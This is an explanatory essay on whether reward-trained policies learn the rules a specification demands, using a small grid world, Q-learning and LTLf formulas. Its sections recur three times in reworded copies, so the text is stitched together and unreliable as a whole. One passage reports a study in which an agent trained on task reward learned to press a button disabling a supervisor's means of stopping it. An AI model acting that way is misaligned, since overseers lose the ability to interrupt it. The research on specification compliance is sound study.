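# Do Reinforcement-Learned Policies Encode the Constraints a Specification Demands?

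## What would it mean for a learned policy to encode a rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. At each step the agent observes its environment, which is whatever it acts on, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and an action that earns nothing now may affect the reward ten steps later.

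Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The people who use a policy often want more from it than a high score. It must never do some things, must do others in a certain order, and must respond in certain ways once something has gone wrong. A specification explicitly states the goal and the rules that every acceptable run must satisfy. If a policy trained on reward behaves as the rules require, it may or may not have learned them, depending on which of several quite different things we mean by "learned".

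### Learning from reward

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trace is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

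The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how small the effect of discounting can be. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A two-step detour therefore lowers the return by about 0.02, but a learner that maximises return will still skip it unless something else in the reward makes up for the loss. When episodes have a fixed maximum length, γ can be 1, and the return is then the undiscounted sum of rewards.

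Q-learning, a classic training method, shows what trial and error amounts to in practice. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. During training the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. After training, the policy is to always take the action with the highest entry. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table. A rule affects the update only to the extent that someone has put it into the reward.

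Putting a rule in the reward is awkward. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that reward design mixes two jobs, stating what the agent should accomplish and guiding it while it learns. They propose stating the task as a logical formula instead, such as "eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles" for a warehouse robot, and judging a policy by its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run it produces satisfies the formula.

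Return and satisfaction probability can rank policies in opposite orders. In an example from the same tutorial, a risky action reaches the target immediately half the time and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck elsewhere. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. Under the specification "eventually reach the target", the slow action succeeds with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the target, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tutorial's formulas give the risky action an expected return of 4.5 and the slow one about 0.74, so a perfect reward maximiser chooses the risky action.

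### A small grid with three rules

The grid below will serve as the running example. The agent starts at S and moves one cell up, down, left or right.

```
4    .    H    .    .    .
3    W    .    .    .    R
2    .    .    A    .    .
1    S    .    L    .    G

     a    b    c    d    e
```

G is the goal, H a hazard, L lava and W water. Stepping on A sets off an alarm, and stepping on R resets it. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the total reward, and every move subtracts 1. There is no discount, and an episode ends at the goal or after twelve moves. The reward does not depend on hazards, lava or alarms.

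During training on this grid, values spread backwards from the goal. Suppose every table entry starts at 0 and α is 0.4. The first time the agent moves from d1 into the goal, it earns 10 − 1 = 9, and the entry for "right at d1" rises to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. When a later run first steps from d2 down to d1, it earns −1 and the best entry at d1 is 3.6, so the entry for that step becomes 0.4 × (−1 + 3.6) = 1.04. After enough episodes, the values reach back to the start.

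The specification requires the agent to reach the goal under three rules: never enter a hazard cell; do not enter lava before visiting water; if the alarm goes off, reset it before the episode ends. Following these rules lowers the agent's return. The straight line through the lava takes four moves and gives a return of 6. Cutting past the alarm without resetting it takes six moves and gives a return of 4. Every route that obeys all three rules takes at least eight moves, so the best return possible without breaking a rule is 2.

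Two of the rules also depend on history. Whether the agent may step on c1 depends on whether it has already been to a3, which can't be determined from its position alone. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the similar example of walking to a target and back. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can express this task, because the right direction depends on which leg the agent is on. The solution is to add the missing history to the state. Here the state has to include the agent's cell, whether it has visited water, and whether the alarm is ringing, which makes 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 states.

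Rules can be checked mechanically only if they are written in a language with an exact meaning. A common choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, gives its syntax and semantics. LTLf formulas combine facts that are true or false at each step, such as "hazard" (the agent is on a hazard cell), using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Temporal operators relate one step to others.

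The hazard rule is **G ¬hazard**. G means "always", so G φ holds at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later step through the last.

The alarm rule is **G(alarm → F reset)**. F means "eventually", at this step or a later one in the trace, and "alarm" holds at the step when the agent sets the alarm off. The end of the trace acts as the deadline, which is much of the appeal of finite traces, but it also changes what some formulas mean. G F reset requires infinitely many resets on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it holds exactly when the last step is a reset, as De Giacomo and Vardi show for any formula of that shape. An agent that has to finish at the goal could therefore never satisfy it.

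The correct form of the lava rule is **¬lava W water**, where W is the "weak until" operator. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines it by φ W ψ = (G φ) ∨ (φ U ψ). The ordinary "until", φ U ψ, holds if ψ holds at some step from now on and φ holds at every step before that. It is too strong here because ¬lava U water requires the agent to visit water eventually, while the rule in words allows an agent that always avoids lava never to visit water.

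Slips of this kind are common. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave short exercises to students and to researchers from a symposium on finite-trace logics. The researchers got about a third of their formulas wrong, and even they sometimes confused the two kinds of until. So when a policy breaks a formula, the formula may not match the rule its author had in mind.

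Another operator, X ("next"), isn't needed for the three rules but appears in many others. X φ holds if there is a next step and φ holds at it, so it is always false at the last step of a trace. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) pairs it with a weak next, which is always true at the last step. The paper also restates the known result that any LTLf formula can be translated into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time. Monitors, the programs that check traces against rules, can run on this automaton.

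Two traces can be checked by hand. Take first

a1, b1, b2, c2, d2, d1, e1

and number the steps from 0. The agent never touches b4, so the hazard rule holds. It never touches lava, so G ¬lava is true and the lava rule holds as well (with the strong until it would fail, since there is no water anywhere on the route). At step 3 the agent is on c2 and "alarm" is true. F reset now needs the agent on e3 at some step from 3 to 6, and it never gets there. The implication is false at step 3, which makes the alarm rule false for the whole trace.

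The other trace crosses the lava:

a1, a2, a3, b3, b2, b1, c1, d1, e1

Again there is no hazard. Water is true at step 2 and lava is false at steps 0 and 1, so ¬lava U water holds regardless of the agent walking onto c1 at step 6. The alarm never goes off, so "alarm → F reset" is true at every step without any reset. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction because the rule never required the agent to do anything.

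### Four things that "encodes the rule" can mean

Suppose someone trains an agent on this grid and claims that it has learned the three rules. The weakest reading of that claim is observed compliance, meaning that the policy broke none of the rules in the runs someone watched. Say the agent always starts at a1, has settled on the eight-move route through b3 and c3, and completes a hundred test runs without a violation. Those runs are all identical, because nothing in the grid is random and a finished Q-table always picks the same action in the same state.

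A stronger claim is that the policy complies from every relevant starting state. Which states are relevant is a choice, and a reasonable one here is every cell except the hazard, the lava, the alarm and the goal, with the alarm silent and no water visited yet. That leaves sixteen starts. The policy with the perfect record can easily fail this test. If the agent never visited the top left corner during training, the table entries for a4 are all still 0, and its move there depends on how the program breaks ties. If ties go to "right", it walks into the hazard at b4.

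Suppose a policy passes from all sixteen starts because it always crosses the middle column at c3 or c4 and never sets off the alarm. If it is placed on c2 with the alarm ringing, the direct route to the goal takes three moves and returns 7, while the route past the reset cell takes five and returns 5. The policy will very likely go straight to the goal if training never penalized leaving the alarm unreset. It complied from every ordinary start but lacks compliance under pressure, by which I mean obeying a rule once its trigger has occurred and obeying it reduces reward.

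## What would it mean for a learned policy to encode a rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. At each step, the agent observes the situation and picks an action. Its environment, which is whatever it acts on, then changes and returns a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and an action that earns nothing now may affect its reward ten steps later.

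Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The people who use a policy often want more from it than a high score. There may be things it must never do, things it must do in a certain order, and things it must do once something has gone wrong. A specification explicitly states the goal and the rules that every acceptable run must satisfy. If a policy trained on reward behaves as the rules require, whether it has learned them depends on which of several quite different things "learned" means.

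### Learning from reward

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each possible next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trace is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

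The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates how discounting affects the return. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A two-step detour therefore lowers the return by about 0.02. Despite this small difference, a learner that maximises return will skip the detour unless something else in the reward makes up for it. When episodes have a fixed length, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards.

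Q-learning, a classic training method, shows what trial and error amounts to in practice. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. After training, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. The update includes a rule only to the extent that someone has put it into the reward.

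Putting a rule in the reward is awkward. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward design combines two jobs, stating what the agent should accomplish and guiding it while it learns. The paper instead states the task as a logical formula, such as "eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles" for a warehouse robot, and judges a policy by its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run it produces satisfies the formula.

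Return and satisfaction probability can rank policies in opposite orders. In an example from the same tutorial, a risky action has a 50% chance of reaching the target immediately, but otherwise leaves the agent permanently unable to reach it. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. Under the specification "eventually reach the target", the slow action succeeds with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the target, with discount factor γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tutorial's formulas give the risky action an expected return of 4.5 and the slow one about 0.74, so a policy that maximises expected return chooses the risky action.

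### A small grid with three rules

The grid below will serve as the running example. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right.

```
4   .       hazard  .       .       .
3   water   .       .       .       reset
2   .       .       alarm   .       .
1   start   .       lava    .       goal

    a       b       c       d       e
```

Stepping on c2 sets off an alarm, and stepping on e3 resets it. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each move, with no discounting. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after twelve moves. The reward does not depend on hazards, lava or alarms.

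Learning on this grid spreads backwards from the goal. Suppose every table entry starts at 0 and α is 0.4. The first time the agent moves from d1 into the goal, it earns 10 − 1 = 9, and the entry for "right at d1" rises to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. When a later run first steps from d2 down to d1, it earns −1 and the best entry at d1 is 3.6, so the entry for "down at d2" becomes 0.4 × (−1 + 3.6) = 1.04. After enough episodes, the values spread back to the start.

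The specification asks the agent to reach the goal under three rules: never enter a hazard cell; do not enter lava before visiting water; and if the alarm goes off, reset it before the episode ends. Following these rules lowers the highest return the agent can get. The straight route through the lava takes four moves and returns 6. Going past the alarm without resetting it takes six moves and returns 4. Every route that obeys all three rules takes at least eight moves, so the highest return without breaking a rule is 2.

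Two of the rules also depend on history. Whether the agent may step on c1 depends on whether it has already been to a3, which can't be determined from its position alone. Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same point about the task of walking to a target and back, which no reward based only on the current state and action can express, because the right direction depends on which leg the agent is on. The solution is to add the missing history to the state. Here the state has to include the agent's cell, whether it has visited water, and whether the alarm is ringing, which makes 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 states.

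Checking rules mechanically requires a language with an exact meaning. A common choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi define its syntax and semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf formulas combine facts that are true or false at each step, such as "hazard" (the agent is on a hazard cell), using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Temporal operators relate one step to others.

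The hazard rule is G ¬hazard. G means "always", so G φ holds at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later step up to the last.

The alarm rule is G(alarm → F reset), where "alarm" holds at the step when the agent sets the alarm off and F means "eventually", at this step or a later one in the trace. The end of the trace acts as the deadline, which is much of the appeal of finite traces. Finite traces also change what some formulas mean. G F reset requires infinitely many resets on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it holds exactly when the last step is a reset, as De Giacomo and Vardi show for any formula of that shape. An agent that has to finish at the goal could therefore never satisfy it.

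The lava rule should be written ¬lava W water, where W is the "weak until" operator. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines it by φ W ψ = (G φ) ∨ (φ U ψ). The formula φ U ψ, with U for "until", holds if ψ holds at some step from now on and φ holds at every step before that. ¬lava U water would therefore oblige the agent to visit water eventually, whereas the rule in words doesn't require an agent that always avoids lava to visit water.

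Slips of this kind are common. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave short exercises to students and to researchers from a symposium on finite-trace logics. Even the researchers got about a third of their formulas wrong, and their errors included confusing the two kinds of until. So when a policy breaks a formula, it's worth checking whether the formula matches the rule its author intended.

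The three rules don't need the operator X, or "next", but many others use it. X φ holds if there is a next step and φ holds at that step, so it is always false at the last step of a trace. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) pairs it with a weak next, which is always true at the last step. Any LTLf formula translates into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time. Monitors, the programs that check traces against rules, can use this automaton.

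It is easy enough to check a short trace by hand. Take

a1, b1, b2, c2, d2, d1, e1

and number the steps from 0. The agent never touches b4, so the hazard rule holds. It never touches lava, so G ¬lava is true and the lava rule holds as well (with the strong until it would fail, since there is no water on the route). At step 3 the agent is on c2 and "alarm" is true. F reset now needs the agent on e3 at some step from 3 to 6, and it never gets there. The implication is false at step 3, which makes the alarm rule false for the whole trace.

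Another trace crosses the lava:

a1, a2, a3, b3, b2, b1, c1, d1, e1

Again there is no hazard. Water is true at step 2 and lava is false at steps 0 and 1, so ¬lava U water holds even though the agent walks onto c1 at step 6. The alarm never goes off, so "alarm → F reset" is true at every step even though no reset occurs. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the agent satisfies the alarm rule only because the rule's condition is never met.

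### Four things that "encodes the rule" can mean

Suppose someone trains an agent on this grid and claims that it has learned the three rules. The weakest reading of that claim is observed compliance, which means that the policy broke none of the rules in the runs somebody watched. Say the agent always starts at a1, has settled on the eight-move route through b3 and c3, and completes a hundred test runs without a violation. Nothing in the grid is random, and a finished Q-table always picks the same action in a given state, so all hundred runs are identical.

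A stronger claim is that the policy complies from every relevant starting state. We have to choose which states are relevant, and a reasonable choice here is every cell except the hazard, the lava, the alarm and the goal, with the alarm silent and no earlier visit to water. That leaves sixteen starting states. The policy with no recorded violations can easily fail to comply from all of them. If the agent never visited a4, the top left corner, during training, the table entries for that cell are all still 0, and its move there depends on how the program breaks ties. If ties go to "right", the agent moves into the hazard at b4.

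A policy can pass from all sixteen starts by always avoiding lava and never setting off the alarm. From c2 with the alarm already ringing, the direct route to the goal takes three moves and returns 7, while the route past the reset cell takes five and returns 5. If leaving the alarm unreset never reduced reward in training, the policy will very likely go straight to the goal. It lacks compliance under pressure, which means obeying a rule once its trigger has occurred and obedience lowers reward.

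Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, works through nearly the same situation on FrozenLake, a standard test grid in which the agent crosses ice with holes in it. Two eight-move routes reach the goal and satisfy a rule of the form G(act → F reset). One steps on the activation square and later on the reset. The other never touches the activation square, and we can't determine from its return or its satisfaction probability how the agent would behave if it did.

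Testing whether a policy obeys a rule when obeying loses reward is, formally, just testing compliance from a longer list of starting states. The eighty states include all those with a ringing alarm, a tester can run the policy from each, and a finished policy doesn't see the reward anyway. These cases still deserve separate attention, because training pushes against a rule exactly where obeying it loses reward. Bacchiani gives the example of a grid called Safe Interruptibility, in which the task reward favours pressing a button that disables a supervisor's means of stopping the agent, and the specification forbids pressing it. With the task reward alone, the agent learned to press the button in 47 of 50 training runs. With rewards built from the specification, it left the button alone in all 50.

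The last claim is that the policy's computation represents the rule and uses it. A policy can obey the rule under pressure without this. For example, a policy might go to d3 from any cell in columns a to d, avoiding hazard, lava and alarm, then step across to e3. Once in column e, it only ever walks down to the goal. From a1, this route takes eight moves, the same as the other lawful routes. From c2, with the alarm ringing, it takes two extra moves, but the policy still follows it and resets the alarm every time. It would also go to e3 if the grid had no alarm, because it doesn't track whether one is ringing. A tester could reveal this by starting the agent on e2 with the alarm already on, a state the policy never reaches by itself after setting off the alarm. The agent would step down to the goal and leave the alarm ringing.

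Representing a fact and using it are also separate requirements. If a network receives "alarm ringing" as an input, a researcher can probably recover that fact from its internal activity, even in the network with the e3 habit. The network uses the fact only if its action depends on it, in which case changing only the internal record of the alarm should change the agent's route.

Evidence for some of the four claims doesn't establish the rest. A network might track the alarm perfectly, head for the reset cell when that takes two moves, and skip it when it takes six. The network encodes the rule, and the rule affects what the agent does, but the policy trades compliance off against reward, which a specification that says "always" doesn't permit. Tests of a policy's behaviour are therefore still necessary, even when there is evidence about its internals.

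A related idea is implicit reasoning, in which a network works out the consequences of actions internally, without writing out steps or calling a planner. An agent with a Q-table doesn't do this when it acts, because training has already reduced the consequences to numbers that it looks up. A network might do the same lookup in a compressed form. Or it might compute, on a grid it has never seen, that stepping on c2 will require it to go round by e3, so the shortcut saves nothing. The two kinds of network make the same moves on a grid they have seen thousands of times.

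### Why grid worlds, and what they leave out

Researchers often use toy grids because they can work out the best policy exactly. Murphy explains that dynamic programming finds this policy when the states fit in a table and the transition probabilities are known. The method starts at the end of the episode, when no reward is left, and works backwards, choosing the best action in every state with one move left, then two, and so on. The grid in the running example has 80 states and allows at most 12 moves, so the whole solution is a table of 960 entries.

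In that table, the best possible return from a1 is 6 and the best lawful return is 2, so obeying the rules lowers the best return by exactly 4. If a trained policy breaks a rule, we can determine, where elsewhere we would have to guess, whether no lawful route existed, whether one existed but had a lower return, or whether the learner failed to find it. Bacchiani uses these exact values throughout, scoring every learned policy against the optimum and computing satisfaction probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

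Exact checking with a lookup table works only in small environments. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ states, far too many to list in a table. Bacchiani calls the small environments a real limitation, especially for claims about deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) or continuous control, and adds that on larger problems the exact verdicts would become statistical. Lookup tables are a more serious problem for the claim about internal computation, because they have almost none to examine. The designer made "alarm ringing" part of the state, and the table just has separate rows for it.

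Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments. A policy trained and tested on a single fixed map has shown at most the first kind. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* acknowledges this limitation.

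## What would it mean for a learned policy to encode a rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the situation and picks an action, and the environment changes and returns a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and an action that earns nothing now may affect the reward ten steps later.

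Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The people who use a policy often want more from it than a high score. There are things it must never do, things it must do in a certain order, and things it must do after something has gone wrong. A specification explicitly states the goal and the rules that every acceptable run must satisfy. A policy trained on reward may behave as the rules require. Whether it has learned them depends on what "learned" means, and the word can mean several different things.

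### Learning from reward

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its trace is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

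The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the size of the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so a two-step detour lowers the return by about 0.02. That difference is small, but a learner that maximises return will still skip the detour unless something else in the reward makes up for it. When episodes have a fixed length, γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum.

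Q-learning, a classic training method, shows what trial and error amounts to in practice. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps exploring. After training, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table. The update includes a rule only so far as somebody has put it into the reward.

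Putting a rule in the reward is awkward. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out that reward design mixes two jobs, stating what the agent should accomplish and guiding it while it learns. They instead state the task as a logical formula, such as "eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles" for a warehouse robot, and judge a policy by its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run it produces satisfies the formula.

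Return and satisfaction probability can rank policies in opposite orders. In an example from the same tutorial, a risky action reaches the target immediately half the time and otherwise leaves the agent permanently unable to reach it. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the target with a small probability ε at each step. Under the specification "eventually reach the target", the slow action succeeds with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the target, with discount factor γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tutorial's formulas give the risky action an expected return of 4.5 and the slow one about 0.74, so a policy that maximises expected return chooses the risky action.

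### A small grid with three rules

The grid below will serve as the running example. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right.

```
4   .       hazard  .       .       .
3   water   .       .       .       reset
2   .       .       alarm   .       .
1   start   .       lava    .       goal

    a       b       c       d       e
```

Stepping on c2 sets off an alarm, and stepping on e3 resets it. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and every move subtracts 1. Rewards are not discounted, and an episode ends at the goal or after twelve moves. The reward does not depend on hazards, lava or alarms.

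Learning on this grid spreads backwards from the goal. Suppose every table entry starts at 0 and α is 0.4. The first time the agent moves from d1 into the goal, it earns 10 − 1 = 9, and the entry for "right at d1" rises to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. When a later run first steps down from d2 to d1, it earns −1 and can expect 3.6 from d1, so the entry for "down at d2" becomes 0.4 × (−1 + 3.6) = 1.04. After enough episodes, the values spread back to the start.

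The specification asks the agent to reach the goal under three rules: never enter a hazard cell, do not enter lava before visiting water, and if the alarm goes off, reset it before the episode ends. Following these rules lowers the agent's return. The straight line through the lava takes four moves and returns 6. Cutting past the alarm without resetting it takes six moves and returns 4. Any route that obeys all three rules takes at least eight moves, so it returns at most 2.

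Two of the rules also depend on history. Whether the agent may step on c1 depends on whether it has already been to a3, which can't be determined from its position alone. Jothimurugan and colleagues similarly point out that no reward based only on the current state and action can express the task of walking to a target and back, because the right direction depends on which leg the agent is on. Adding the missing memory to the state solves this problem. Here the state has to include the agent's cell, whether it has visited water, and whether the alarm is ringing, which makes 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 states.

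Checking rules mechanically requires writing them in a language with an exact meaning. A common choice is linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). De Giacomo and Vardi give its syntax and semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf formulas are built from facts that are true or false at each step, such as "hazard" (the agent is on a hazard cell). The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine these facts, and temporal operators relate one step to others.

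The hazard rule is G ¬hazard. G means "always", so G φ holds at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later step up to the last.

The alarm rule is G(alarm → F reset). Here "alarm" holds at the step when the agent sets the alarm off, and F means "eventually", at this step or a later one before the trace ends. The end of the trace acts as the deadline, which is much of the appeal of finite traces. Finite traces also change what some formulas mean. On an infinite trace, G F reset would require infinitely many resets. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, any formula of that shape depends only on the last step, so G F reset holds exactly when the last step is a reset, and an agent that has to finish at the goal could never satisfy it.

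The lava rule should be written ¬lava W water, where W is the "weak until" operator. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines it by φ W ψ = (G φ) ∨ (φ U ψ). Here U is the ordinary "until": φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at some step from now on and φ holds at every step before that. The formula ¬lava U water would be too strong because it requires the agent to visit water eventually, while the rule in words lets an agent that always stays away from lava skip water.

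Slips of this kind are common. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, gave short exercises to students and to researchers from a symposium on finite-trace logics. About a third of the symposium group's formulas were wrong, and even some of these researchers confused the two kinds of until. So when a policy breaks a formula, it's worth checking whether the formula matches the rule its author intended.

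The three rules don't need the operator X, or "next", but many others use it. X φ holds if there is a next step and φ holds there, so it is always false at the last step of a trace. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) pairs it with a weak next, which is always true at the last step. Any LTLf formula can be translated into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time. Monitors, the programs that check traces against rules, can use this automaton.

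It is easy enough to check a short trace by hand. Take

a1, b1, b2, c2, d2, d1, e1

and number the steps from 0. The agent never touches b4, so the hazard rule holds. It never touches lava, so G ¬lava is true and the lava rule holds as well (with the strong until it would fail, since there is no water on the route). At step 3 the agent is on c2 and "alarm" is true. F reset now needs the agent on e3 at some step from 3 to 6, and it never gets there. The implication is false at step 3, which makes the alarm rule false for the whole trace.

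Another trace crosses the lava:

a1, a2, a3, b3, b2, b1, c1, d1, e1

Again there is no hazard. Water is true at step 2 and lava is false at steps 0 and 1, so ¬lava U water holds even though the agent walks onto c1 at step 6. The alarm never goes off, so the alarm rule, "alarm → F reset", is true at every step without a reset, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

### Four things that "encodes the rule" can mean

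Suppose someone trains an agent on this grid and claims it has learned the three rules. The weakest reading of that claim is observed compliance, meaning that the policy broke none of the rules in the runs someone watched. Say the agent always starts at a1, has settled on the eight-move route through b3 and c3, and completes a hundred test runs without a violation. Those runs are all identical, because nothing in the grid is random and a finished Q-table always picks the same action in a given state.

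A stronger claim is that the policy complies from every relevant starting state. Which states are relevant is a judgment call, and a reasonable choice here is every cell except the hazard, the lava, the alarm and the goal, with the alarm silent and no earlier visit to water. That leaves sixteen starts. The policy with the perfect record can easily fail this test. If the agent never reached the top left corner during training, the table entries for a4 are all still 0, and its move there depends on how the program breaks ties. If ties go to "right", the agent moves into the hazard at b4.

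A policy could pass from all sixteen starts by always avoiding lava and never setting off the alarm. If that policy is placed on c2 with the alarm ringing, the direct route to the goal takes three moves and returns 7, while the route past the reset cell takes five and returns 5. The policy will very likely go straight to the goal if training never penalized leaving the alarm unreset. It lacks compliance under pressure, which means obeying a rule when its trigger has occurred and obeying it reduces reward.

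*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) works through nearly the same situation on FrozenLake, a standard test grid in which the agent crosses ice with holes in it. Two eight-move routes reach the goal and satisfy a rule of the form G(act → F reset). One steps on the activation square and later on the reset. The other never touches the activation square, and how the agent would behave if it did cannot be inferred from the route's return or satisfaction probability.

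Formally, this is just compliance from a longer list of starting states. The eighty states include all those with a ringing alarm, a tester can run the policy from each, and a finished policy doesn't see the reward anyway. The states where obeying a rule loses reward still deserve separate attention, because those are the states where training pushes against the rule. Bacchiani gives the example of a grid called Safe Interruptibility, in which the task reward favours pressing a button that disables a supervisor's means of stopping the agent, and the specification forbids pressing it. With the task reward alone, the agent learned to press the button in 47 of 50 training runs. With rewards built from the specification, it left the button alone in all 50.

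The last claim is that the policy's computation represents the rule and uses it. A policy can keep following the rule under pressure without this. For example, a policy might go to d3 from any cell in columns a to d, avoiding hazard, lava and alarm, and then step across to e3. Once in column e, it only moves down to the goal. From a1 this adds no moves, since the route takes eight, like the other lawful ones. From c2, with the alarm ringing, it adds two moves, but the policy still goes that way and resets the alarm every time. It would also go to e3 if there were no alarm on the grid, because nothing in it keeps track of whether one is ringing. A tester could detect this by starting the agent on e2 with the alarm already on, a state the policy never reaches by itself after setting off the alarm. The agent would step down to the goal and leave the alarm ringing.

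Representing a fact and using it are also separate requirements. If a network receives "alarm ringing" as an input, a researcher can probably recover that fact from its internal activity, and this could be true even of a network with the e3 habit. A network uses the fact if its action depends on it, in which case changing only the internal record of the alarm should change the agent's route.

The four claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A network might track the alarm perfectly, head for the reset cell when that takes two moves, and skip it when it takes six. The network encodes the rule and the rule affects what the agent does, but the network trades it off against reward, which a specification that says "always" doesn't permit. Tests of a policy's behaviour are therefore needed even when there is evidence that it encodes the rule internally.

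Implicit reasoning, a related idea, means working out the consequences of actions inside a network, without writing out steps or calling a planner. An agent using a Q-table does no such reasoning when it acts. It looks up a value that already reflects those consequences because of training. A network might do the same thing in a compressed form. Or it might compute, on seeing a grid for the first time, that stepping on c2 will require a detour through e3, so the shortcut saves nothing. On a grid seen thousands of times, either kind of network could make the same moves.

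### Why grid worlds, and what they leave out

Researchers often use toy grids because they can know the right answer. Murphy explains that dynamic programming finds the best policy if the states fit in a table and the researcher knows the transition probabilities and rewards. The method starts at the end of the episode, when no reward remains, and works backwards, choosing the best action in every state with one move left, then two, and so on. The grid in the running example has 80 states and at most 12 moves, so the solution is a table of 960 entries.

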